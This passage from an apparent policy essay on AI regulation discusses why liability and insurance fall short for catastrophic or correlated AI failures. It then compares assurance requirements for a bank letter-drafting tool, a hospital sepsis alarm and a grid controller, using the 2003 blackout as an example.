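Liability works poorly for disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a system has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year, so society should be willing to spend up to that much each year to remove the risk. If the company is worth $10 billion, its own expected loss is only $1 million a year, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Victims may also struggle to prove that a model caused their injury or that its developer was careless.

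*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that regulation should add to existing liability and that compliance should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees, because liability "cannot do the job on its own". Keeping companies liable even when they comply gives them a reason to act on dangers that the regulator has not noticed, though a company that has followed every rule may find this unfair.

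Insurance can turn the risk of a future lawsuit into a cost paid now. An insurer that charges less for safer systems acts as a private regulator. Insurers of steam boilers, for example, were sending out inspectors in the nineteenth century. Insurers need data on past losses, which exist for driverless cars but barely exist for AI agents.

Insurance also works best when losses do not all happen at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hospitals, each with a 1 per cent chance per year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year and will very rarely pay more than $20 million. If all the hospitals use the same model and one fault affects them all, the expected cost is still $10 million, but there is a 1 per cent chance of a $1 billion bill. The insurer may then refuse to cover AI or set a limit far below the possible damage. American nuclear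 plants must carry insurance, but they also need a licence, and the law caps what the industry pays for one accident. Insurance could therefore replace approval for many everyday uses, where claims are frequent and separate, but not for the uses where the case for guarantees is strongest.

### Three uses compared

How much assurance to require depends on how bad a failure could be, whether it is reversible, how soon people would notice it, and whether anyone can write a specification of correct behavior. The table compares a bank's letter-drafting tool, a hospital's sepsis alarm, and an AI controller for a power grid.

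| | Drafting aid | Sepsis alarm | Grid controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe failure | Misleading letter to a customer | Death after a missed case | Regional blackout |
| Can anyone undo it? | Usually | No | Only in part |
| Time to notice a fault | Minutes to days | Weeks or months | Seconds, often too late |
| Specification | For permissions, not for good letters | None for who will develop sepsis | Yes, for the grid's physical limits |
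| Suitable requirement | Internal testing and strict limits on access | Outside testing in each hospital | Safety case with a proved checker and a fallback |

Suppose the drafting aid writes 1,000 letters a day, makes a mistake in 1 per cent of them, and staff catch four out of five mistakes. Two faulty letters a day then reach customers. If each costs $50 to correct, the bank loses about $25,000 in a working year, so a $100,000 outside audit would cost as much as four years of mistakes. The bank should focus instead on what the tool can access. Its mistakes stay small if it can only save drafts, but if it can also send payments, the bank should assess it as a payment system.

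The sepsis alarm needs much stronger evidence, but nobody could prove that it catches every case. A hospital can instead run it silently, recording its warnings without showing them to staff. The hospital would need about 370 patients with sepsis to estimate the share of cases the alarm catches, to within 5 percentage points. In the first Michigan study, one hospital stay in 15 involved sepsis. At that rate, a hospital with 20,000 stays a year would have enough patients in just over three months. An outside team should analyse the results, and the hospital should decide beforehand what result would rule the alarm out. The silent run doesn't test whether nurses respond to the warnings in time, so the hospital should then introduce the alarm ward by ward, in random order, and compare how patients fare.

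Monitoring a grid controller would catch errors too late, because a blackout can spread in minutes. But the equations of the grid and the limits of its lines are known, so the operator can check every proposed setting before applying it and use a conventional solver when a setting fails the check. A regulator can reasonably require a proof that the checker enforces those limits, however the AI chooses its settings.

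The operator still needs a safety case, because the checker relies on data about the state of the grid. In August 2003 a software fault silenced the alarms in an Ohio control room, and the staff did not realise that they were losing lines. About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. A checker that had been proved correct would still have approved settings that overloaded the remaining lines if it had used the staff's outdated information about which lines were working. The regulator should therefore also ask how the operator would find out that this information was wrong.
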